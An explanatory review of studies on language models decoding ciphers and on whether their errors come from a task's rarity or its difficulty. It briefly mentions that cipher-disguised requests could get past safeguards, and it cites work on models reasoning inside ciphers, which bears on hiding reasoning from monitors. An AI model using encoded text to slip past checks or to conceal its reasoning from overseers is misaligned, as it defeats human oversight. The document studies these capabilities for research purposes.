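GPT-4o decrypted only 12% of the Atbash messages exactly, but its average similarity score was 0.51, far above the floor. Maskey and colleagues call this partial comprehension, and they worry that a model may understand enough of a disguised request to act on it. But GPT-4o could have reached that average by partly decrypting most messages, or by nearly solving some and producing nonsense for the rest.

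Scores just above the floor are even weaker evidence of decryption. Claude's similarity score on Vigenère was 0.31, but the Vigenère text in this test kept its spaces. A model that guessed fluent English with words of the right lengths would match all the spaces and could score higher than the filler text without decoding a letter.

The individual mistakes are more informative. GPT-4o mini changed "Patients with hypertension" into "patience with your expectations" but then got the advice about blood pressure nearly right. Claude decoded every word of a line of Shakespeare in Atbash, "No good at all that I can do for him", but added two words that made it sound more normal, giving "It does no good at all that I can do for him". Gemini's "uvwxyz" sentence is a well-known saying, so Gemini may have recognised it from a few decoded words and still failed on the first word.

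Shakespearean text lowered exact match from 0.39 to 0.30 for Claude and from 0.24 to 0.08 for GPT-4o, while GPT-4o's similarity stayed at 0.34. Both kinds of text used the same ciphers, so ignorance of the cipher can't explain the drop. The models seem to have combined decoding with guesses about what an English sentence probably says. Such guesses help with ordinary prose but cause errors when the wording is unusual. The paper's averages for separate kinds of text are mostly higher than its overall averages, so they seem to cover a different selection of ciphers, and the differences between them are safer to use than the scores themselves.

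Language models have almost certainly been trained on Shakespeare, whose plays are all over the internet, although Maskey and colleagues describe the Shakespearean and dialect texts as styles that models have not been trained on. Shakespeare's lines are better described as less predictable than modern prose. Length could also partly explain the lower scores on these passages if they were longer than the other texts. GPT-4o scored 0.29 on short texts and 0.19 on long ones, and GPT-4o mini fell from 0.23 to 0.04, although Claude's score barely changed.

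### An RSA cipher that is really a substitution

Maskey and colleagues class RSA with AES as "hard", and for real RSA they are right. A recipient chooses two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n* along with an exponent *e*. Anyone can encrypt a number *m* that is smaller than *n*:

c = m^e mod n

Here "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The recipient decrypts with a second exponent *d*, chosen so that *e* × *d* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). Finding *d* from the public numbers is believed to be about as hard as finding the two primes. *The RSA Cryptosystem (SageMath)*, a chapter from a university's course notes, generates a 154-digit modulus as a classroom example, and real keys are longer.

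The modulus in this test was 3233, with *e* = 65537. A few minutes with a pocket calculator are enough to break it:

1. Trying small primes soon gives 3233 = 61 × 53.
2. (61 − 1)(53 − 1) = 3120.
3. Exponents that differ by a multiple of 3120 have the same effect. Since 65537 = 21 × 3120 + 17, the exponent acts as 17.
4. 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1, so *d* = 2753.

The capital letter A has the character code 65. Encrypting it gives 65^17 mod 3233 = 2790, and decrypting that gives 2790^2753 mod 3233 = 65. These numbers are often used in teaching. Another version of the same chapter, *The RSA Cryptosystem*, uses 65537 and 3120 to check a piece of code.

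The prompts did not include the modulus or the exponent, so a model would have had to guess them to use this method. But it didn't need them to decrypt the text. A number below 3233 can encode only one character, so each character had to be encrypted separately. The same character always became the same number (the space was always 1992), which makes the cipher a simple substitution with numbers in place of letters.

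The solved RSA example in the few-shot prompt confirms this. It begins 2790 2235 1773 1992 and stands for a sentence that begins "And I am". The sentence contains 18 of the 26 lower-case letters, and the missing ones (*b*, *f*, *j*, *k*, *p*, *q*, *x* and *z*) make up only about 7% of English text. The example is therefore most of a codebook. Another RSA message printed in the paper starts like this:

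2159 2170 1313 1992 281 2185 2160 2412

All eight numbers appear in the solved example, and looking them up gives "The cour". (The paper's table of samples prints this ciphertext beside a different sentence, "It was a bright sunny day", which is presumably a slip in preparing the table.)

With the codebook in the prompt, no model got more than 1% of the RSA messages exactly right, and the best similarity score was 0.24. A model that looked up only the letters in the example would have scored far higher. The label "RSA" may have led the models to treat the task as impossible. The messages also averaged 1,309 tokens, so a model that copied out each number next to its letter could have reached the reply limit before finishing.

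### Does rarity in training explain the scores?

Maskey and colleagues conclude that language models decrypt text only when the encryption method occurs in their pretraining text, and that they "cannot generalize to arbitrary substitution of characters". Most of the scores are compatible with this. Morse and Bacon both replace each letter with a fixed code and lengthen the text by similar amounts, but Morse is far more common on the internet, and it was the only one of the two that the models could read. The increase in token count explains little on its own, since no model could read Rail Fence text, which is slightly shorter in tokens than Caesar text.

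The study does not establish the explanation, though. It did not measure how often the nine methods appear in public text. It also tested only one Caesar shift, which the paper describes as frequently seen, so there is no rare shift to compare it with. Apart from the toy RSA, no item used an arbitrary substitution.

Claude's score of 0.92 on Atbash is also hard to reconcile with the claim. The authors attribute GPT-4o's poor Atbash result to the cipher's rarity in training text. If Atbash is rare in every model's training data, Claude generalised to it. If it was common only in Claude's, then rarity has to be measured separately for each model, which outsiders can't do. The authors do accept that o4-mini's 0.88 suggests reasoning models generalise better to new substitutions.

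GPT-4o's trouble with Atbash is still the study's best candidate for under-generalisation. When given examples, it decoded 90% of the Caesar messages and 17% of the Atbash ones. Both tests used the same texts, reply limit and number of steps, and almost the same number of tokens. Obstacles common to both ciphers can account for about ten percentage points of the Atbash failure rate, so most of the gap must come from the difference between the two rules. The study did not check whether GPT-4o could write out the Atbash alphabet when asked.

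The paper gives SECRETKEY as the keyword for both Vigenère and Playfair, but its printed messages don't fit that keyword. In the solved Vigenère example, the C of "Company" becomes *e*, whereas SECRETKEY would make it *u*. The whole sentence fits the ten-letter key CYQTDIBVYD if each space also uses up a letter of the key, and a second printed message fits another ten-letter key, DNGLDSHFNH. In Playfair, the letter pair YN becomes LY in one printed message and XF in another, which is impossible with a single key. The key therefore seems to have changed from message to message, so the solved examples didn't help in finding the next one. In principle, about 15 letters determine a ten-letter Vigenère key, but a 100-character message provides only about eight letters for each position of the key, and few human solvers would find that easy to work with.

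| Method | What the model had to do | Could failure be under-generalisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar, Morse | apply a well-known rule | not for the leading models, which mostly succeeded |
| Atbash | apply a fixed letter-for-letter rule | yes, especially for GPT-4o |
| Bacon | cut an unbroken string into fives and look up each group | possibly, if the model can do the cutting |
| Rail Fence | find the number of rows and keep track of positions | possibly, if the model can keep track |
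| Toy RSA | look up numbers in the example, or solve a number puzzle without it | possibly, with the example and enough room |
| Vigenère, Playfair | recover an unknown key from one short message | weak evidence |
| AES | find a random 128-bit key | no |

Bacon and Playfair text also loses its spaces, so even a perfect decoder might miss an exact match. The missing spaces can't explain the zero exact-match scores, because a reply that lacked only the spaces would still get a high similarity score, and the actual similarity scores were between 0.12 and 0.23.

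### Ciphers invented for the test

Invented ciphers are a better test of whether models can read only what is common online. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested models on nine ciphers, three of them invented for the study. It used each cipher to encrypt 262 imitation private records, such as a sentence giving someone's birthday and passport number, which made 2,358 items. Each prompt contained three solved examples, from which the model had to infer the rule. The table shows the percentage of items that four of the models decrypted exactly.

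| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o (August 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | 83 | 60 | 73 | 38 |
| Atbash | 75 | 79 | 59 | 3 |
| Polybius (letters become grid coordinates) | 73 | 79 | 44 | 0.4 |
| Vigenère | 2 | 7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reverse (text written backwards) | 64 | 15 | 11 | 25 |
| SwapPairs (neighbouring characters trade places) | 7 | 32 | 0.4 | 2 |
| ParityShift (invented) | 58 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
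| DualAvgCode (invented) | 5 | 50 | 24 | 0 |
| WordShift (invented) | 39 | 30 | 8 | 8 |
| All nine | 45 | 41 | 26 | 9 |

ParityShift changes each character according to whether its code number is odd or even. The researchers had just devised this cipher, so text in it was unlikely to be on the web, yet Claude read 58% of the text. This contradicts the strict claim that models can decrypt only ciphers that appeared in their pretraining data. The results are still consistent with a weaker claim, that models decrypt ciphers better when those ciphers are more common in that data. Most models did better on rot-13 than on the invented ciphers, and GPT-4o again read a Caesar cipher much better than Atbash.

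o1's 50% on DualAvgCode is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues modelled that cipher on a puzzle that OpenAI had used to demonstrate o1, so OpenAI's own model may have had some practice.

o1 decoded only 15% of the reversed texts, which familiarity can't explain either, since writing backwards is a well-known idea. Based on the errors, Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning models overanalyse simple tasks. Telling the models which algorithm was used raised DeepSeek-R1's score by about 32 points and o1-mini's by 14, but Claude's by only 5. Much of DeepSeek-R1's difficulty was therefore in identifying the algorithm, which it could apply once told.

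The Vigenère results are more informative here than in the other study because, if the examples in a prompt share a key, as the set-up implies, a solver can recover it by subtracting each plaintext letter from the corresponding ciphertext letter. The best model still scored only 7%.

Li and colleagues also found that models guess from context. Models replaced words with synonyms, which letter-by-letter decoding would not produce. When Li and colleagues added noise to the 40 most predictable texts, Claude's accuracy fell from 59% to 25%, and o1-mini's from 24% to 6%.

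A model's score can depend heavily on the test. Given one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro decrypted 4% of the Caesar messages of Maskey and colleagues, and GPT-4o decrypted 90%. Their ranking was reversed on the rot-13 messages in *CipherBank*, where, given three examples, Gemini decrypted 55% and GPT-4o 38%. The studies used different shifts, prompts and texts, and different versions of at least GPT-4o, so we can't tell which difference caused the reversal.

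### Results from 2026

Newer models routinely read simple ciphers. Sweigart (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, reports that DeepSeek's fast model and Gemini 3 Pro read the rot-13 message about the name Christopher, as OpenAI's model did. DeepSeek's visible working shows that it recognised the likely cipher, converted the letters one at a time, guessed "UNDERSTAND" and then checked the guess letter by letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, had added words to Shakespeare without correcting itself. However, a single message in the most familiar shift is a very easy test.

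In early 2026, models still had difficulty with arbitrary substitutions when they also didn't know what language the original text was in. In the deciphering test in *Rashid*, which used simple substitution, the model consistently mistook enciphered Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French for English. Neural networks can learn to solve such ciphers, though. *ALICE* (2025) describes one trained specifically on substitution ciphers. Without being told the language, it read a 256-character passage from an encrypted seventeenth-century Latin book with 2.8% of the characters wrong.

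By the second half of 2026, general models were solving historical ciphers that people had failed to solve. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, describes asking the model to choose an unsolved cipher and solve it. It picked two lines of 32 numbers from a 1653 book by the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart. The book also contains 32 numbered petitions. The model found that the first number in each line picks out a word in the first petition, the second number picks out a word in the second petition, and so on. The first letters of those words spell a rhyming prayer for King Charles II.

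This took 44 minutes and 176,000 tokens, about 115 times the token limit in the study by Maskey and colleagues. Commenters on *claude fable solves a historical cipher* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, linked to a claimed refutation and asked whether the numbers appear in the original edition, since Jaff cites an 1834 reprint. If the word counts are right, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. English has about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, so 64 letters of sensible English carry about 205 bits, and a search through a billion possible rules would use up only 30 of them. Doubts about the edition would then be about who composed the cipher and when.

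In October 2026, The Straits Times reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved a Napoleonic military code from 1809 in six hours (*‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*). Researchers have moved on to harder ciphers. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests attacks on designs such as the block cipher FEAL-4.

These examples were selected because they succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. Jaff had spent months trying to get other models to solve a historical cipher, and told Fable 5.1 to avoid the hardest ones. The conditions were also much more favorable than in the 2025 studies. Fable 5.1 could search online and drop puzzles it was making no progress on, and for a longer Urquhart cipher of 285 numbers it wrote programs to do the counting.

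## Do models fail because a task is rare or because it is hard?

GPT-4o decoded Caesar messages far better than Atbash ones, but nobody had measured how common the two ciphers were in its training data or in public text. A firmer test needs two versions of a task that require the same work but differ greatly in how often they appear online. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues built several such pairs and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on them. They predicted the results from how developers train language models.

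### Predicting errors from the training objective

McCoy and colleagues expect next-word prediction to leave traces in a language model's behavior even when people use the model for arithmetic or codebreaking. They apply reasoning from biology, where researchers often explain an animal's abilities by the problems its ancestors had to solve. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried food. An adaptation can also cause trouble in new surroundings, as the human taste for fat does where fatty food is plentiful.

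"Embers of Autoregression" makes three predictions. Models should do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, because the training data contains more examples of the common ones. They should also do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks with only one right answer, where likelihood ought to be irrelevant. Likely input text should help too, but less.

These predictions concern relative difficulty, and McCoy and colleagues say they are not arguing that models can't do the rare tasks. For most tests they therefore used the same plain prompts for both versions of a task, without asking for step-by-step work. They also left instruction training out of their analysis because it is much shorter than the initial training. That was a reasonable simplification for GPT-4, but it is less safe for newer models trained specifically to reason.

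### Common and rare versions of the same task

Rot-13 and rot-2 require the same procedure and differ only in the size of the shift. Rot-13 is about 60 times as common in internet text, partly because people in online forums use it to hide spoilers. Each prompt stated the shift and gave one solved example. GPT-4 decoded about half of the rot-13 sentences but only 2% of the rot-2 sentences.

When tested on all 25 shifts, GPT-4 scored 82% at a shift of 1, 76% at a shift of 3, and less than 3% at every other shift except 13. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are also the most common online. Writers often use a shift of 1 as a first example, and Julius Caesar used 3. If the main difficulty were counting through the alphabet, the score at a shift of 2 should have fallen between the scores at 1 and 3.

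The ranking among the common shifts is harder to explain. Rot-13 is by far the most frequent in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of forum posts and articles explaining ciphers than the text they searched, but they couldn't check this.

The other pairs gave similar results:

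| Task | Common version | Rare version | GPT-4, common | GPT-4, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | shift of 13 | shift of 2 | about 50% | 2% |
| Write in Pig Latin | add "-ay" | add "-uv" (invented) | 39% | 13% |
| Form an acronym | first letters | second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Apply a formula | × 9/5 + 32 | × 7/5 + 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words | alphabetical order | reverse order | 80% | 32% |

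Some of these pairs are better matched in difficulty than others. Finding the second letter of a word may require spelling it out, while finding the first may not. Sorting backwards might also be harder than sorting forwards. McCoy and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4 sort numbers, since web text mentions descending order about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. GPT-4 scored 80% on descending and 82% on ascending order, so sorting backwards isn't hard for it in general.

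The best-matched comparison is between versions of Pig Latin that differ only in whether they add "-way", "-ay", "-yay" or "-hay" to words that begin with a vowel. GPT-4's accuracy at writing Pig Latin fell from 42% for the most common version to 23% for a rare one, although the endings differ by only a letter or so. The version made no significant difference when GPT-4 translated Pig Latin back into English, perhaps because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

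### Likely and unlikely answers

To vary the likelihood of the answer, McCoy and colleagues started with 100 sentences from the news site Global Voices, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They used another language model to replace some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Then they shuffled the words to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" All three versions take the same letter-by-letter work to decode from rot-13, but GPT-4 got 51% of the original sentences right and only 13% of the shuffled ones.

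Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 put the words of a reversed text back in order 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. For translating Pig Latin into English, the figures were 83% and 28%. The likelihood of the input had a smaller effect. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences in rot-13 and 11% of unlikely ones.

Counting lets us compare the effects of rarity and difficulty directly, because larger numbers take more counting but aren't always rarer. Round numbers such as 30 appear in text much more often than neighbours such as 29. GPT-4 counted a string of 30 letters correctly, but also answered 30 for a string of 29. For lists of words, its accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how common the right number was and 0.70 with how large it was. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orderings matched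 exactly.) McCoy and colleagues also compared common numbers with rarer neighbours of the same average size, and the models did much better on the common ones.

Another test used the likely sentences with one word in each changed to a similar-looking word that was grammatical but odd. "Well, if they don't come, so be it" became "Well, if they don't code, so be it." Both models produced the expected word more often than the one actually in the message. GPT-4, for example, changed "otters" to "others" and "of their owl" to "of their own".

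### How a familiar word can outweigh the letters

McCoy and colleagues explain such errors with Bayes' theorem. Let *c* be the ciphertext, and let *A* and *B* be two possible readings of it. Then

P(A | c) / P(B | c) = [P(c | A) / P(c | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The left side is the posterior odds, or how strongly a decoder should prefer *A* to *B* after examining the ciphertext. The first factor on the right is the evidence from the letters. The second is the prior odds, or how common *A* is as a piece of text compared with *B*. A perfect decoder rules out the wrong reading because it could not have produced the ciphertext, so the prior odds make no difference. But a language model has learned the cipher only approximately, so it gives the wrong reading some probability, and how common each reading is can then determine which one it chooses.

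One rot-13 sentence in the tests began "Sorry, Annathon writes", and GPT-4 changed the name to "Annabeth". Suppose, for illustration, that the letters favour Annathon by 100 to 1, but that Annabeth is 1,000 times as common in text. The posterior odds of Annathon against Annabeth are

100/1 × 1/1,000 = 1/10

The letters favour the right name by 100 to 1, but the model still rates the wrong name 10 times as likely. The two names differ in four letters, so each letter contributes odds of a little over 3 to 1. If the model could read each letter with odds of 10 to 1, the letters would favour the right name by 10,000 to 1, and it would become 10 times as likely as the wrong one. A moderate improvement in reading letters can therefore eliminate the error.

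Li and colleagues found that 38% of one model's errors on rot-13 were wrongly decoded names, and only about 1% were failures of reasoning.

The formula also suggests that the prior should have more influence on a model's mistakes when the cipher is rare, because a model with less practice in a cipher gets weaker evidence from the letters. GPT-4's answers to rot-13 messages were on average 3.4 single-character edits away from the correct text, while its answers to rot-10 messages were 68.4 edits away. Some of the rot-10 answers were famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

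Not every error fits this pattern. GPT-4 decoded the start of a rot-2 sentence, "This decision was influenced", as "This decryption was engineered", although "decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision". The prompt was about ciphers, which probably made "decryption" more likely. A prior that takes the whole prompt into account could explain this, but it would make the theory harder to refute. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to isolate a different prior, a model's preference among shifts. The prompts contain random letters, which fit all 26 shifts equally well, so any consistent preference has to come from the model.

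McCoy and colleagues claim only that a language model should behave like a system that calculates these odds, not that it does calculate them. A good human codebreaker with a smudged message would also prefer familiar words. A drop in accuracy on unlikely text is therefore evidence that the model reads the letters unreliably, but it isn't enough to show that it lacks the general method.

### Separating the causes across 25 shifts

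The plain prompts also did not show how well GPT-4 would do on rare shifts if it wrote out its steps. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B on decoding seven-letter words. The tests covered every shift from 1 to 25 and five levels of word probability, from ordinary words such as "mariner" to strings such as "xcbrouw". Every word was two tokens long in GPT-4's tokenizer. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts. When it wrote out the steps, decoding one letter at a time, its average accuracy rose to 32%.

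Prabhakar and colleagues looked for signs of three influences. Output probability should make likely words easier at any shift. Memorisation should help most at 13, the most common shift. What they call noisy reasoning is a general method that sometimes goes wrong, so its accuracy should fall as the number of steps grows. A decoder can undo a shift of *n* by going back *n* places or forward 26 − *n*, so the shortest route has

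m = min(n, 26 − n)

steps per letter. If each step has an independent chance *e* of going wrong, a seven-letter word comes out right with probability (1 − e)^(7m). With an error rate of 1% per step, for example, accuracy would be 93% at a shift of 1, 43% at 12 and 40% at 13, and would then rise again towards 25. Noisy reasoning alone would therefore make 13 the hardest shift.

All three models showed signs of all three influences. Accuracy mostly fell as the shift grew towards 12 and recovered towards 25, but it jumped at 13. Output probability, shift frequency and the number of steps all had statistically significant effects on GPT-4's answers. At the larger shifts, GPT-4 made some of its errors by moving in the wrong direction, such as forward 20 places instead of back 20.

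This kind of mistake suggests another explanation for the jump at 13. GPT-4 might do well there because going forward and going back lead to the same letter, so it can't get the direction wrong. Prabhakar and colleagues also recorded whether the letters in GPT-4's written steps were correct, which helps to test this explanation. Each row of the table is based on 100 words.

| Words and shift | All steps correct | Final answer correct | Wrong steps, correct answer | Correct steps, wrong answer |
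|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely words, shift 13 | 16 | 70 | 55 | 1 |
| Most likely words, shift 4 | 26 | 53 | 34 | 7 |
| Least likely words, shift 13 | 16 | 26 | 19 | 9 |
| Least likely words, shift 4 | 21 | 8 | 1 | 14 |

GPT-4 got all the steps right less often with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 4, as noisy reasoning would predict. It did better at 13 only on the final answer. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for this familiar shift GPT-4 could also use what it had memorised to go straight from the enciphered word to the answer, and so recover from bad steps. The alternative explanation doesn't predict this, although comparing 13 with 12 would be a better test because the number of steps is almost the same.

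The probability of the word also had little effect on the steps. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 got all the letters right in its steps for 16 of the most likely words and 16 of the least likely ones, but its final answers were right for 70 of the most likely words and 26 of the least likely. Most of the difference therefore arose when it assembled the letters into a word. If the steps give S, T, A and Z, a model may write "STAY", which is right if the Z was a mistake but wrong if the word really was "STAZ".

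The written steps helped even when they contained errors. When Prabhakar and colleagues told GPT-4 to think about each letter but write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy was about as low as with the plain prompt.

### The same task with numbers

Prabhakar and colleagues then gave GPT-4 an equivalent task in which the message was a list of numbers instead of letters. The model had to shift each number back, wrapping round at 26. With a shift of 13, the list 5, 6, 13, 11 becomes 18, 19, 0, 24. GPT-4's accuracy was nearly perfect across the shifts, and most of its few failures were unfinished replies.

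This shows that GPT-4 could do the arithmetic for every shift, including the rare ones. Its failures with letters must therefore have come from something that the number version removed, rather than from an inability to subtract, wrap round or repeat an operation several times. One possibility is the need to convert between letters and positions in the alphabet. Another is a tendency to produce familiar words, which wouldn't affect a list of numbers because it doesn't spell anything.

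The comparison is not quite fair, because the number prompt spelled out the formula and the ordinary letter prompt did not. Prabhakar and colleagues also tried a letter prompt that gave the formula and the position of every letter in the alphabet. GPT-4 did better with this than with the ordinary letter prompt, but its accuracy was still well below its accuracy with the number prompt, and it still peaked at a shift of 13. Converting each letter to a number and back adds steps, which could explain some of the remaining errors but not the peak, because the conversion is the same at every shift.

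GPT-4 could do the general calculation but applied it unreliably to letters, and familiar shifts and words made up for some of the errors. So a low score at a shift of 12, for example, doesn't mean that it had learned to undo only a few well-known shifts.

### A model trained to reason

OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024. Users can't read its chain of thought but can see how many tokens it used. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the 2023 tests on this model.

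The likelihood of the answer still had a large effect. On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more tokens for unlikely answers in all four tasks where this was tested.

The effect of task frequency was much smaller. Across the five pairs of tasks, o1-preview did about equally well on the common and rare versions. But many of its scores were close to 100%, which could have hidden a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with *i*, o1-preview was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded shift ciphers equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 when the answer was a likely sentence, but did worse with a shift of 12 when the answer was less likely. The Bayesian account would predict this,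 because a likely sentence can make up for weak evidence from the letters.

Rare tasks could also take more tokens with little or no loss of accuracy. When forming acronyms, o1-preview got 100% right with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second letters. It also used far more on the rare shift cipher. On the other three pairs of common and rare tasks, token use was almost the same. Measuring only accuracy would miss these extra tokens, which could lead to failures if the model had a tight token limit.

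### Newer models

Later studies confirm some of this. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o on 25 texts of English words and 25 of nonsense words, and gave it the shift.

| GPT-4o, decoding | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The gap between scores on English and on nonsense words is large at every shift. The decline in English scores from a shift of 3 to a shift of 9 is harder to interpret, because 3 is both the most common of the three shifts and the one that takes the fewest steps. Scores on nonsense words did not clearly decline, but each score is based on 25 texts, so differences of about ten points could be chance.

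Musawi and Lu also asked models to write out the table of letter substitutions before answering. GPT-4o wrote correct tables but applied them badly. At a shift of 6, it got only 10% of the English texts right and none of the nonsense ones, averaged over encoding and decoding. With nonsense words, Alibaba's open reasoning model QwQ-32B often expressed doubt about its decoded text because it wasn't English, and ran out of tokens before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, expressed the same doubts about the one nonsense message they asked it to decode, but got it right.

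Rare shifts are much less of an obstacle for reasoning models when the answer is a likely word. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested 25 words from Prabhakar and colleagues' most likely group at each of the 25 shifts. GPT-4o averaged 79.5% when simply asked to think step by step. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, scored 93.6% at its lowest effort setting and 98.4% at its highest. The higher score means only ten errors in 625 words, so o3-mini must have been able to undo the rare shifts as well as the common ones. With a different prompt, the same model at the same setting scored only 24.6%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to answers in the wrong format.

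The tests of o3-mini didn't include unlikely words, so we can't tell from them whether it overcame the effect of output probability. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026) found in *All Code, No Thought* that models can translate some ciphers accurately but are less accurate when they reason in them, especially when the ciphers are rare.

The models of late 2026 are very good at simple symbolic tasks when they have time to reason. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 of them on elementary problems, including sorting, reversing text and following arbitrary rules for symbols. It apparently had no separate category for ciphers. Each problem came in four versions, and a model passed a problem only if it got every version right in all four attempts. On the mathematical and symbolic problems, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 97.5% at high effort and 55.1% at low effort.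 Some other models' scores fell much less at low effort.

Kelly and colleagues didn't measure how common each version was or how likely its answer was, so their results are only indirect evidence about rarity. Familiarity did cause some errors. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and overlooked the detail that had changed. That is less than 1% of all answers, but few of the problems were altered puzzles, so the rate on such puzzles could be much higher.

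## What happens when a familiar problem is disguised?

Altered puzzles like those of Kelly and colleagues can show how much a model depends on recognising a familiar problem. Testers keep the reasoning a problem requires but change or remove whatever makes it familiar. A model that has learned the general method should score about the same on both versions. If a model scores lower on the altered version, it may have been relying on recognising the problem, or the altered version may be harder.

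### Familiar tasks under changed rules

In 2023, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models in this way on 11 tasks. They treated a task as a function f_w(x), where *x* is the input and *w* is the set of conditions people normally take for granted, such as writing numbers in base 10. An ordinary test gives the model a new *x*, but Wu and colleagues changed *w* and stated the change in the prompt.

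The sum 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, where each column carries at nine. In the right column, 7 + 5 makes one nine and three units, so the solver writes 3 and carries 1, and the left column gives 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 two-digit sums in each base, and chose ones whose answers differ from those in base 10, so that a model that ignored the stated base would get them wrong. When GPT-4 answered directly, it got 100% right in base 10 and 23% in base 9. Its base-9 score rose to 39% when it reasoned step by step.

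They checked whether the model understood the base by asking it which number comes after each of 200 numbers. Half of these ended in the base's highest digit, so finding the next number required a carry (in base 9, 18 is followed by 20). GPT-4 got 90% right. Even if all its mistakes were on those numbers, it carried correctly 80% of the time. A two-digit sum needs at most two carries, and at that rate the chance of getting both right would be 64% (0.8 × 0.8), well above 39%. Misunderstanding the base therefore can't explain most of the failures. But counting up by one is easier than adding 7 and 5 in base 9, so GPT-4 could still have had trouble with the single-digit sums.

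The table shows GPT-4's results on six of the tasks when it thought step by step, in percent.

| Task | Change | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check on changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | base 9 instead of 10 | 98 | 39 | 90 |
| Predict a program's output | positions in a list count from 1, not 0 | 74 | 25 | 91 |
| Give the coordinates of objects | north and south trade places | 98 | 71 | 100 |
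| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | knights and bishops trade places | 88 | 54 | 100 |
| Draw logical conclusions | premises contradict common sense | 99 | 83 | 97 |
| Name a note in a famous tune | a different key | 64 | 45 | 94 |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so the chess result is worse than it looks. The checks on whether a model understood the rule are most useful when it fails them. On the programming task, GPT-3.5 passed 97% of the checks under the usual rule but 21% under the changed one. It may not have understood the changed rule, so its low score on the changed programs is weak evidence about its ability to follow a program.

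Some of the changed rules were more familiar than others. When answering directly, GPT-4 scored 82% in base 8 and 63% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but only 23% in base 9 and 38% in base 11, which are closer to base 10. When reasoning step by step, Google's PaLM-2 scored 95% with north and south swapped and 84% with the usual directions. Wu and colleagues suggest that its training data included graphics software in which the vertical axis points down.

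"Reasoning or Reciting?" concludes that the two can coexist. Most models scored above chance on most of the changed tasks, and models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the changed ones too, which suggests that part of the skill transfers. The gaps between the two sets of scores suggest that another part is tied to the usual conditions. When the numbers to be added went from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 83% in base 10 and from 39% to 15% in base 9. The paper takes this as a sign of memorisation, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 can't have memorised most of their sums. A better explanation is that it had a well-practised procedure for base 10 and a less reliable one for base 9. With 16 solved examples in the prompt, it got 88% of the two-digit sums in base 9 right.

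In a few of the tasks, a model could undo the change instead of working through the changed problem. For example, if a logic problem about dogs becomes one about headphones, the model can put the dogs back and solve the familiar problem. Later studies have mostly kept the rules the same and changed only how the problem looks.

### Linguistics puzzles in a new spelling

In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem gives some words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver works out the grammar to translate new ones. Contestants need no knowledge of the language, but a model that already knows it, as GPT-5 knows Welsh, can translate without that reasoning. To prevent this, Khouja and colleagues respelled each language by swapping its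 letters according to a fixed scheme. The grammar stayed the same, but the words no longer looked like anything in the training data.

Respelling the words in a problem carelessly can ruin it. Turkish has an ending that means "without", like the English "-less", and its vowel depends on the last vowel of the word. The ending is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* or *ı*. The vowels in each pair sound alike because speakers make them with similar positions of the tongue and lips. The table shows two ways of respelling four Turkish words. Only the vowels change, to keep the pattern visible.

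| Meaning | Turkish | Pairs of vowels move together | Each vowel moves separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| without a house | evsiz | ovsuz | avsöz |
| without salt | tuzsuz | tızsız | tezsez |
| without milk | sütsüz | sitsiz | sotsoz |
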